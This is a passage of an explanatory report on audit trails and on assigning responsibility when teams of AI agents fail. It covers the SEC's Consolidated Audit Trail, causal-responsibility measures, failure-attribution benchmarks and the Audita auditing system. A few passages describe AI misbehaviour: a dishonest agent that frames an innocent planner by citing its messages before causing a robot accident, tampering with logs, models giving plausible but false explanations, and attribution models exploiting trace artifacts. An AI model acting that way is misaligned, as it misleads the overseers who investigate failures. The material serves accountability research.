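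Timing was another difficulty. Kirilenko and colleagues' records timed trades to the nearest second and numbered those within the same second in sequence. This was enough to put trades in order on one exchange, where a single computer matched them all, but not to show whether a sale in Chicago came before or after one in New Jersey, where share traders were reacting in under a hundredth of a second.

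The staff also had to combine share records from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC usually sent brokers electronic requests, known as "blue sheets" after the colour of the old paper forms. These returned completed trades with the customer's name, but no orders, changes or cancellations. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that other records covered particular markets in different formats, and that joining them was slow and prone to error.

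### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in operation.

Each firm that handles an order reports receiving it, sending it on, changing it, cancelling it or carrying it out. Every report has an identifier that connects it to the reports before and after. If a broker sends a customer's order for 1,000 shares to two exchanges, and one sells 600 while the other cancels the remaining 400, the system joins these reports under one order number. A separate code for each customer lets an investigator follow the same person across several brokers. Regulators can use this record to look for someone who repeatedly places and cancels large orders, without waiting for an informant.

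Yet the trail would not have shown the two most disputed actions of 6 May, because it covers shares and options on them, and both Waddell & Reed's program and Sarao's fake orders were in E-mini futures. It would have helped most with the later part of the crash, when shares like Accenture lost almost all their value on some exchanges. An investigator tracing the whole event would still have to match the trail with futures records kept elsewhere.

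It has also cost far more than planned. The SEC expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year. The initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and after some savings the budget for 2026 was about $156 million. Costs rose mainly because of the quantity of data. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2026 budget works out at roughly a dollar per million events, though the total is still a large expense for the firms that share it.

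Privacy has been equally contentious, because the original design put the trades and personal details of ordinary investors into one database. In 2020 the SEC let the operators leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it let them leave out the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the operators delete the personal data they already held. Investigators can still use a customer's code to follow that customer's trades, but they have to ask brokers for the name.

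Opponents have also sued. In one lawsuit, they dispute the SEC's power to require the audit trail, and the court put the case on hold until July 2026. In another, a federal appeals court in 2025 threw out the SEC's method of dividing the costs, and opponents challenged the replacement in March 2026. Also in 2026, the SEC opened a review of the whole system and asked for comments on its purpose, scope, cost, security and effect on civil liberties.

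Critics who want the trail closed argue that a government should not keep a record of every investor's trades on the chance that some will prove useful, and that a single store of such records is an attractive target for thieves. Replacing names with codes weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, since someone who knows a few of a person's trades might be able to work out which code is theirs. Supporters want to keep the trail because it is now the only source that lets regulators follow orders across all the share markets. The brokers' self-regulatory body shut down its older order records in 2021 because the new trail replaced them.

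The 2010 crash is a reason to keep the linked orders and do without the names. It took five years to charge Sarao, and investigators most needed a sign that one account was behind so many cancelled orders. Once they have that, they can ask a broker for the name, but they can't recover cancelled orders that nobody kept. The same reasoning would favour spending some of the money on linking the trail to futures records, which investigators needed more than dates of birth.

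### Records for teams of AI agents

The travel company from the earlier examples could easily leave the same gaps in its logs. Suppose its hotel agents reserve rooms provisionally while they compare prices, and release most of them a few minutes later. A hotel's pricing program raises its rates in response to the reservations, and the agents pay more. If the company logs only completed bookings, an investigator will find a series of expensive rooms and nothing to explain the prices. The log has to include actions that agents started and then abandoned, because other programs may have reacted to them.

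Timestamps alone are also not enough to establish the order of events. If the flight agent's clock is three seconds fast, its log may show it sending a date after the hotel agent has already used it. Numbering the messages avoids this problem. If one log shows that the flight agent sent the date in message 17, and another shows that the hotel agent received message 17 before booking, then the date came first, even if the timestamps suggest otherwise.

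The agent's identifier already records the model version, but the company should also store the instructions and information the agent had for each decision. These correspond to the trading firms' programs, which researchers never saw. A model's written explanation of its choice is also worth keeping but is less reliable than a record of what the agent received and did, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the choice.

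Customers' names and passport numbers can go in a separate file under a code, with fewer people allowed to open it. An investigator can then trace a bad booking through every agent that handled it, and look up the traveller only when it is time to offer a refund.

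## Measuring each party's share in causing an outcome

Good records show what each party did, but not how much its actions affected the outcome. That depends on what would have happened if the party had acted differently, which no log contains. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed several tests for this, and the tests can give different results when many parties contributed to the same harm.

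Suppose a company uses an AI orchestrator and three AI reviewers to check invoices. Its payment software pays an invoice if the orchestrator and at least two reviewers approve it. A fraudster sends an invoice for £12,000 for work that nobody did. All four agents approve it, and the software pays.

### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test gives a sensible answer for the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had withheld approval, the company would have kept the money whatever the reviewers did, so the approval is a but-for cause. But if Reviewer A had rejected the invoice, B and C would still have supplied the two approvals the software needed, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. Under the test, no reviewer caused the payment, although it could not have happened without at least two of them. This problem, called overdetermination, led Thompson to amend the test for public officials.

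The test also fails when one action pre-empts another. Suppose the software stops counting once it has two reviewers' approvals. A and B approve first, the company pays, and C's approval arrives a second later. Only A's and B's approvals had any effect, but the but-for test treats A and C alike, because the company would still have paid if either one alone had been missing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses the standard example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later.

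The test counts too many omissions as causes. Suppose any of 100 employees could have opened the payment queue and stopped an invoice, but only the accounts manager had the job of checking it. The money would have stayed in the bank if any one of them had acted, so the test counts all 100 omissions as causes.

Lawyers have a partial remedy called the NESS test. It counts an action as a cause if the action was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The orchestrator, A and B were together sufficient for the payment, but the orchestrator and B alone were not, so A's approval is a cause. Halpern objects that the test does not define "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning and drinking the tea look sufficient for death, so the test seems to count Claire's action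 as a cause even though David's shot killed Pamela.

### Halpern and Pearl's account

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, replaced the single but-for question with a procedure. For the invoice it goes as follows.

1. List the relevant variables and the values each can take. Here each agent approves (1) or rejects (0), and the company pays (1) or does not (0).
2. Write an equation for each variable that depends on others. The company pays if O = 1 and A + B + C ≥ 2, where O is the orchestrator's decision and A, B and C are the reviewers'.
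3. Enter what happened, which is 1 for every variable. An action that did not occur cannot be a cause.
4. Change the action under examination and look for a contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables, in which this change alters the outcome.
5. Check that the original action still produces the outcome under that contingency, even if other steps on the way to the outcome keep the values they really had.
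6. Remove anything inessential. "Approved the invoice and saved a copy" is not a cause if approving it was enough.

A suitable contingency for Reviewer A is that B rejects the invoice. The company then pays if and only if A approves, so A's approval is a cause. The same argument works for B and C. The orchestrator needs no contingency.

To handle the late approval, the modeller must add variables for whether the software counted each reviewer's approval. C's approval would matter only if A or B had rejected the invoice. But the software did not count C's approval, and if that stays fixed, C's approval cannot produce a payment, so it fails the fifth step. A's approval passes, because if C's approval remains uncounted and A rejects, only B's approval is left. Halpern argues more generally that the model must contain something that differs according to which party was the cause. In a shooting,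 this might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. For the invoice, it is a record of which approvals the software counted, so a log that lists only the approvals is not enough.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later made the rule stricter. A contingency may hold other variables only at their actual values. We can no longer suppose that B rejected the invoice, so A's approval alone is not a cause. Any two reviewers' approvals together are a cause, and each approval is "part of a cause". This version has the advantage of separating the orchestrator, which could have stopped the payment by itself, from the reviewers, which could not.

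Neither version solves the problem of the 100 employees. To solve it, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock added a ranking of how normal different situations are. A contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Accounts managers normally check the queue and other employees normally don't, so the manager's omission is a cause and the other employees' omissions are not. Judgements of normality can draw on how often something happens, moral rules, conventions and legal standards. For example, a seat belt that fell short of the legal standard might count as a cause of a death, but one that met the standard and broke under extreme force would not.

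### How close each party came to deciding the outcome

Halpern and Pearl's account says whether an action was a cause, but not how important it was. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this party's action becomes decisive. An action that was not a cause has a degree of 0. The orchestrator's approval was already decisive, so its k is 0 and its degree is 1. Reviewer A's approval becomes decisive once one other reviewer switches to rejection, so its k is 1 and its degree is 1/2. In an election that a candidate wins 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch first. If the result is 6–5, each of the six voters who backed the winner has a degree of 1.

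If n reviewers all approve and the software needs m approvals, each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/(n − m + 1). With ten reviewers and a threshold of two, it is 1/9. A company could therefore lower every reviewer's degree by adding reviewers without raising the threshold. That would also make fraud easier, since a false invoice would have more chances to collect two approvals. So although a low degree can mean that responsibility was widely spread, it doesn't show that the safeguards were good.

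Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. A lone voter who decides an election 1–0 has a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred winners in a 100–99 vote, though most people would think the hundred share the responsibility that the lone voter bears alone. There is some evidence that people's judgements follow a similar rule, but Halpern notes later research suggesting that people also consider how many ways an action could have become decisive.

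### Dividing the whole outcome

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can be used to divide a fixed total among the parties. If the four agents give their approvals one at a time, there are 24 possible orders. In each order, one agent's approval completes the set that the software requires. An agent's Shapley value is the proportion of orders in which its approval completes the set.

| Orchestrator's place in the order | Agent that completes the set | Number of orders |
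|---|---|---|
| First | Second reviewer to approve | 6 |
| Second | Second reviewer to approve | 6 |
| Third | Orchestrator | 6 |
| Fourth | Orchestrator | 6 |

The orchestrator completes the set in 12 of the 24 orders, so its value is 1/2. The reviewers complete it in the other 12, four times each, so each has a value of 1/6.

| Party | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
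|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each reviewer | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Total for all four | | 2.5 | 1 |

Shapley values must add up to one here because exactly one approval in each ordering of the approvals triggers the payment. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, because each depends on how close a single party's action was to being decisive, and several parties' actions can be decisive at once. If C had rejected the invoice, for example, the orchestrator, A and B would each have had a degree of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3, while C would have had zero on both.

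The degree of responsibility is more useful to someone repairing the system, because it shows that changing the orchestrator alone would have stopped this payment, whereas changing one reviewer would not. The Shapley value is more useful for splitting a sum. It would assign £6,000 of the loss to whoever answers for the orchestrator and £2,000 to whoever answers for each reviewer, although a court or a contract might divide the money quite differently.

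### What a party believed

The measures so far use everything we learned after the event. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which uses what a party believed before it acted. It is the party's expected degree of responsibility, which is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it thought possible, weighted by the probability it gave to each.

Suppose Reviewer A expected the orchestrator to approve the invoice, and thought it equally likely that both of the other reviewers would approve it or that only one would. If A also approves, its degree of responsibility is 1/2 after a 3–0 vote and 1 after a 2–1 vote. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. This is higher than its actual degree of responsibility because A thought its approval might well be decisive.

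A person's degree of responsibility can differ greatly from their degree of blame. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

A party's degree of blame also depends on whether we use what it believed or what it should have believed. Suppose each of A's two colleagues approves a false invoice with probability p, independently of the other. A's degree of responsibility is 1 if exactly one of them approves, because A's approval is then decisive, and 1/2 if both do, so A's degree of blame is 2p(1 − p) + p²/2. If we use A's belief that p was 0.1, this is about 0.19. If we expect A to have checked the company's records, which showed that the colleagues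 were careless and p was really 0.9, it is about 0.59.

It is hard to say what a language model believes, because the confidence it states may not match how it behaves. This calculation would usually be more useful if done for the person who set up the reviewers, using the error rates that person knew or could easily have found. Even then, the result does not account for intentions or show whether anyone neglected a duty.

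### Decisions made in sequence

Each agent in the invoice example makes one decision, but agents often act many times and respond to one another, which can give the measures strange results. Suppose the orchestrator approved the invoice on Monday, but its instructions would otherwise have made it approve the invoice on Tuesday. To stop the payment, we have to change both Monday's decision and what the orchestrator would have done on Tuesday. Its degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 because its instructions made the payment harder to prevent.

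Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, identified a problem with counting an agent's own backup actions when measuring its responsibility. Their example is an assassin who poisons a glass of water and would have tried again later if necessary. They exclude the backup actions, so the assassin's degree of responsibility stays at 1. This is better because otherwise an agent could reduce its responsibility by planning more ways to do harm.

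They also argue that Halpern's definition can name the wrong parties. A bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim by choosing differently.

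Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore track what information each agent had when it acted. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. They also require that no smaller set of changes would have been enough to change the outcome. Changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not part of the cause.

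They simulated the card game Goofspiel to see how often this matters. In games with 12 actions in total, most runs contained at least two actions that Halpern's definition counted as part of a cause even though the agent would have had different information. Correcting for both problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the scoring method. These percentages from a card game may not apply to an accounts department, but the same kind of error can arise when agents respond to each other's messages.

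### When chance plays a part

Chance makes it harder to know what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a reviewer built on a language model approves false invoices 70 per cent of the time under its current instructions and would approve them 40 per cent of the time under stricter ones. If it approves a false invoice, it is hard to know whether the stricter instructions would have prevented that approval.

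The chance that the stricter instructions would have stopped this particular approval could be anywhere from 43 to 86 per cent. The reviewer now approves 70 of every 100 invoices, and would approve 40 under the stricter instructions. If those instructions only turn approvals into rejections, they would stop 30 of the 70 current approvals, or 43 per cent. But they might also lead the reviewer to approve some invoices that it now rejects. In the extreme case, it would approve all 30 of those and only 10 of the original 70, so the instructions would stop 60 of the 70 current approvals, or 86 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a definite answer by assuming a type of model that rules out some implausible alternatives, so their answer depends partly on that assumption.

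*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) avoids the difficulty by dividing up the probability of harm. Two self-driving cars approach an icy junction. When they brake, the first car fails to stop 20 per cent of the time and the second fails 60 per cent of the time. They crash only if neither stops. Neither brakes, so they are certain to crash.

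To find Shapley values, Mu and Najib calculate the lowest crash probability that the remaining cars could have achieved while some cars stuck to what they did. It is 1 if both cars keep going, 0.6 if only the first does, 0.2 if only the second does, and 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6) if both brake. Each car's share is the average increase in probability from its failure to brake:

- First car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
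- Second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car has the larger share because its better brakes meant it could have done more to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the cars could not have removed the last 0.12 of the risk. If both had braked and crashed anyway, each would have had a share of zero. This is a sensible way to judge the cars' choices, but it measures how much each choice raised the risk of a crash, not whether a different choice would have prevented this one.

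### The cost of the calculation

With four agents, every possibility is easy to check by hand. Each new party doubles the number of groups that a Shapley calculation may have to consider, so 20 parties form over a million. If nobody has written down the equations, the company might have to re-run its agents for every group.

Finding causes is also computationally difficult. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single action is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, so checking a proposed contingency is quick, but no known method always finds one quickly. Deciding this is even harder under the earlier definitions. Mu and Najib show that their calculation needs only a manageable amount of memory, but it may still take too long to finish.

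An investigator can often settle for an estimate. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) searches for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that samples possible sequences of changes and spends more time on the promising ones. To estimate Shapley values, the investigator can sample random orders instead of listing them all. A thousand random orders would estimate a reviewer's share of 1/6 to within about 2.3 percentage points, 95 per cent of the time. The search for causes is riskier, because a method that examines only some of the possibilities can miss a cause altogether.

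### Who chooses the model

A more serious objection is that the results depend on which variables and alternatives the modeller includes. Suppose each reviewer could also have flagged the invoice to a member of staff, which would have held the payment. Any one reviewer could then have stopped the payment alone. Or suppose reviewers A and B run on the same language model and always decide alike, so it makes sense to treat them as one party. Each cell of the table gives the degree of responsibility, then the Shapley value.

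| Assumption | Orchestrator | Reviewer A | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can only approve or reject | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/6 | 1/2 and 1/6 |
| Any reviewer could have held the payment | 1 and 1/4 | 1 and 1/4 | 1 and 1/4 |
| A and B always decide alike | 1 and 1/2 | 1 and 1/2, jointly with B | 0 and 0 |

The agents act the same way in every row, but C's degree of responsibility ranges from 0 to 1. In the last row, C's approval never affects the outcome because A and B supply either both approvals or neither.

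Halpern discusses a similar case in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, the second company is also a cause if the first could have dumped 50 kilograms, but not if the first could only have dumped 100 or nothing. It seems odd that one company's status should depend on options that another company never took. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause, although the law would typically count the second as a contributor too.

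Halpern replies that this dependence is an advantage. People who disagree about causes often disagree about how the world works, and to build a formal model they must state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. This argument is convincing when evidence can settle the dispute. The company can look up whether reviewers had permission to hold a payment and test whether A and B make the same mistakes. It can also re-run the agents with one action changed, a check that Du and Chen (2026) include in the auditing system they propose in *Audita*.

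The reply is weaker when the choice is a matter of judgement, especially if the person building the model has money at stake. Halpern concedes that ranking situations by normality makes this worse, because a modeller could deny almost any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking. Laws, contracts and job descriptions limit that freedom but don't remove it. An investigator should therefore take the list of options from the agents' permissions and instructions before calculating anything, and publish the results for each model that the evidence allows. For the false invoice, all three models give the orchestrator a degree of 1, so the company can fix the orchestrator first while people argue about C.

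The invoice is also an unusually easy case because the payment rule is written in code. Nobody has equations like that for the flash crash, in which thousands of traders responded to one another. Shapley values for the fund, the fast traders and Sarao would mostly reflect the modeller's guesses about what everyone else would have done, even if the figures looked precise.

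## How well automated methods find the agents at fault

The false invoice involved only four approvals and a payment, but a real run by a team of AI agents can contain dozens of messages. A busy company may have hundreds of failed runs to explain each month, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent at fault. Usually, a program receives the log of a failed run and must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

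Suppose the travel company's flight agent misreads a date at step 4. The orchestrator passes the wrong date on at step 5, and the hotel agent books the wrong week at step 9. Correcting any of these steps might have saved the trip, but step 4 is the decisive one because it came first. The definition applies the but-for test to one step at a time, so it has the same trouble with joint causes.

### The Who&When dataset

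In 2025, researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions released Who&When, a collection of logs from 184 failed runs of 127 systems of AI agents. Software had assembled some of the systems for a particular task, and people had designed the others. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They discussed and settled the labels they were unsure of.

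The researchers then asked language models to act as judges, using three procedures. In the all-at-once procedure, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the log one step at a time and stops when it finds a decisive error. In the binary-search procedure, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

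The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. Steps are harder to identify partly because there are more of them. In a 33-step log with four agents, random guessing would find the agent 25 per cent of the time and the step 3 per cent of the time.

Scores on this dataset also depend heavily on which model does the judging. When Du and Chen ran the same three procedures with Qwen2.5-72B, a model anyone can download, it found the agent at fault in 41 to 51 per cent of cases and the step in 26 to 34 per cent, roughly double the earlier step scores.

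### Scores in 2026

Much of the later progress came from training models on labelled failures. Experts label logs slowly, so *AgenTracer* produced labels automatically by repeating failed runs with changes and by planting errors. A small model trained on these labels beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained an even smaller program on an extended version of the same data. On Who&When, which it had not trained on, the program alone did worse than the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But when the language model received the program's estimates along with the log, its step accuracy rose from 22 to 43 per cent. The prompt did not include the correct answer to the agents' task. Some tests do give the judge that answer, but a company investigating a failure often doesn't have it.

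*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds errors by ranking steps according to the words and letter sequences they contain, without using a language model. Its scores on the *Who&When Pro* dataset were the highest in the table, but it did much worse on failures that agents had produced themselves.

| Method | Dataset | Source of failures | Trained on this dataset? | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
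| Best judging procedures, 2025 | Who&When | Natural | No | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon | Who&When | Natural | No | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj, extended | Natural and planted | Yes | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro | Planted | Yes | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant | Natural | Yes | Not tested | 27.1% |

Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers started from successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives good evidence that the error caused the failure, which a human reading a log can only infer. The TraceElephant dataset, described in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), has 220 failures from three agent systems, with no planted errors. The gap between 88.5 and 27.1 per cent suggests that planted errors are much easier to find, although the two datasets also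 differ in size and in the systems they cover.

Duan and colleagues also tested their program on agent systems that were not in its training data. The program found the right step in 49.0 per cent of those runs, while a rule of always choosing the last step was right in 49.4 per cent. A company with its own agent software should therefore test a method on that software's failures before relying on a published score.

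### Finding the label without finding the mistake

Planted errors can leave traces that have little to do with what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined runs of an agent playing a text game in Who&When Pro. The agent's written reasoning continued up to the planted error and then stopped, because the software that resumed the run did not record any later reasoning. A rule that ignored the content of the text and simply chose the last step with reasoning was right in 310 of 311 runs.

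Models trained on these labels relied on that trace. They scored almost 100 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-4.1, which had no special training on the task. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after each error without changing the error itself. The trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of models without this training fell by at most nine.

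Which method does better can also depend on whether the errors are planted or natural. On another dataset, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based program both found 50.3 per cent of the errors. The program found more of the planted errors (65.7 per cent, against 48.1 for GPT-4.1) but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0 per cent, against 54.5). They tied only because about two-thirds of the errors were planted. With equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4.1 would have found 51 per cent and the program 43 per cent.

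Human labelling conventions can make labels predictable too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failures by customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail tasks. They searched each run for a decisive step, an action after which the correct result was no longer reachable, and found one in only 66 runs. In the others the agent had stopped too early, so the researchers labelled the point where it stopped. Across their data, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, but on the failures with a verified decisive step it did little better than chance.

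A method therefore deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond such simple rules. Most failures in this study also involved no wrong action, so someone has to decide when the agent should have continued. That depends on the agent's duties as well as the log.

### When one culprit is the wrong answer

Many runs contain several mistakes. According to *CatchBench* (2026), experts found 841 errors in the 148 runs of the TRAIL dataset, an average of about 5.7 per run. Even when a failure follows from a single chain of events, the first step in the chain may not be the decisive one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, which is the earliest deviation that led to the failure. For example, a vague instruction at step 2 could be the origin of a wrong booking at step 9, but correcting only the booking might still have saved the trip.

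In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. All three marked only 16.2 per cent of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. They sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of a good plan. If one expert thinks an agent should have searched the web before writing code, and another would accept either order, they will fault different steps.

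The researchers then ranked steps by how many experts had marked them, and asked language models to do the same over several readings of each log. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the experts'. On the longer logs, random ranking scored 0.13, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 with three readings of each log, and combinations of three different models scored up to 0.50 with one reading per model.

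They conclude that language models are competent at this task and that earlier scores were low because the datasets accepted only one answer. The evidence only partly supports this. A ranking can score well without putting the most important step first, so the new test is also easier. And when experts disagree, several answers may be reasonable, or some of the experts may be wrong. Nobody re-ran the logs with the experts' suggested corrections, which would have helped distinguish these cases. The disagreement is still a good reason not to punish anyone based on a single label.

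### How Audita works

Audita, the auditing system that Du and Chen proposed in August 2026, replaces the single label with a graded verdict on every party. It is also meant to make the log trustworthy, because a vendor facing a large claim has a reason to alter it. Du and Chen designed it mainly for teams of robots directed by language models, where, for example, a robot arm in a warehouse might move while a worker is within reach.

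1. Every agent signs each message it sends. The message must cite the earlier messages it acts on and state the effect it is meant to have, such as "arm moves to shelf 3". The system rejects commands without citations, and recipients acknowledge what they receive.
2. At regular intervals, software seals the record. It calculates a short code from each message, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code is left. Altering any message would change the final code, and the robot's maker, the warehouse, the insurer and the regulator all hold copies of it.
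3. After an accident, someone defines the harm as a condition that became true at a particular moment, for example that the arm came within half a metre of the worker. The software follows the citations back from that moment.
4. It checks whether each command took effect and contributed to the harm. If a second command to move the arm was sent but a safety lock blocked it, that command drops out here.
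5. It grades the remaining commands by their degree of responsibility, using Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause. Two commands that were each enough to move the arm get one half each. A failure to act can also receive a grade, because a register lists what each party had to do, such as sending a halt signal before a worker enters.
6. It re-runs the incident without each suspected cause. If the harm becomes no less likely, Audita does not report that cause.

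The final verdict records, for each party, which duties applied, whether the party breached them, whether the breach affected the outcome and how serious the harm was. If a supervisor forgot a check that would have changed nothing, the verdict records a breach of duty that did not cause the accident.

Deleting messages makes the verdict less precise but does not clear anyone. If someone deletes one of the two commands that moved the arm, the other command's degree of responsibility becomes a range from one half to one, since the surviving evidence can't rule out that it moved the arm alone. The sealed codes show that a message is missing.

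Signatures do not stop a dishonest agent from sending genuine messages. It could follow the rule "if the planner sends a routine update, cite it and move the arm dangerously; otherwise behave". The planner's harmless update is then a but-for cause of the accident. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents with this type of attack, and the innocent party became a cause in all of them. Audita never found that party culpable, because it requires evidence that the party's own conduct breached a duty.

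### What the tests of Audita found

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner set out the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults in three batches of 480 cases.

They report that 95 to 98 per cent of the harmful outcomes had joint causes, but their counts for the three batches (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) put the second batch at 91 per cent and the total at 95 per cent. Nearly all involved a solver that made an error and an aggregator that had a duty to combine the answers properly. The figure is high partly because of that duty, and the same method would find fewer joint causes in a system whose aggregator only had to pass answers on.

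The main measure was the distance between the degrees of responsibility a method reported and the true ones. Audita's average error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.223 for Shapley values. Some of the judge's error was unavoidable, because it could name only one culprit and most outcomes had two. Shapley values did better than Audita when the agents ran on the smallest of the three models tested.

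The other main test used simulated robot accidents, with patterns taken from 42 public accident records. In 300 incidents that had no culprit, Audita never blamed anyone. The language-model judges named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 incidents, a worker was struck because nobody had sent a required halt signal. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the list of suspects included the party that should have sent the signal.

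Changing only the declared duties, while keeping every causal fact the same, reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases, so whoever writes the register of duties has great influence over the verdict. The company should write the register before an incident and publish it with the result. Otherwise, it could choose duties that clear its own software.

### Where Audita's evidence is weak

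Du and Chen calculated the true degrees of responsibility from the same definitions of cause and duty that Audita uses. Audita's error was zero on five patterns of robot accident. This is good evidence that the software applies the definitions correctly, but not that the definitions match what a court or an experienced investigator would decide. A fairer test would compare Audita's verdicts with those of people who had never seen the formula.

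Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run. It named the right agent 41 per cent of the time and the right step 32 per cent of the time, about the same as the ordinary judges. Audita's advantage over them depends on being able to re-run the incident.

Repeating a run exactly requires the same model, random settings and even processing order, because running several jobs together can slightly change a model's calculations. Companies that rent a model usually can't control all of these, so they have to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs.

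Audita also misses influence outside the recorded messages, such as when one agent edits a file that another reads. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination out of the recorded messages, the system missed 15.7 per cent of the responsibility, but it did not wrongly blame anyone as a result.

Honest mistakes also limit these methods, because a solver can follow every rule, reason consistently and still get the wrong answer. Audita reports such a solver as a cause but not as culpable. Du and Chen prove that, where such mistakes are possible, no test that uses only the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Doing both would require the auditor to know the right answer to the task.

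The tests were also small and simulated. The calculation took 0.92 seconds with eight possible causes but 62 seconds with 14, and at that rate of growth, 20 would take more than an hour. Signing and storing messages needs few resources by comparison, with a complete incident taking up about 118 kilobytes. A company could sensibly adopt the signed record now and treat the automated findings of fault as experimental.

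### Choosing between log reading, replay and human review

The experts who worked for In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes to read each of the longer logs. At that rate, if three people each read the logs from 400 failures of this kind a month, they would spend about 620 hours in total.

Replay saves people's time but uses a lot of computing. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located decisive steps in 47 failed programming runs by restarting each run from different points and measuring how often it succeeded. A single run could need more than 200 restarts. The median decisive step came 28 per cent of the way through the run.

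Du and Chen give a rule for how large a difference has to be when results vary by chance. Suppose we re-run the incident n times as it happened and n times without the suspected cause. To be at least 1 − α confident that the cause raises the risk of harm by δ or more, the harm must be less frequent in the second set by at least

δ + 2√(ln(4/α)/(2n))

With 95 per cent confidence and a δ of 10 percentage points, a company that runs each version 100 times can report a cause only if the share of runs ending in harm drops by about 40 points. If the share falls from 70 to 40 per cent, the company needs about 220 runs of each version. It is therefore worth narrowing the list of suspects before replaying anything.

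For the travel company, a reasonable procedure would be:

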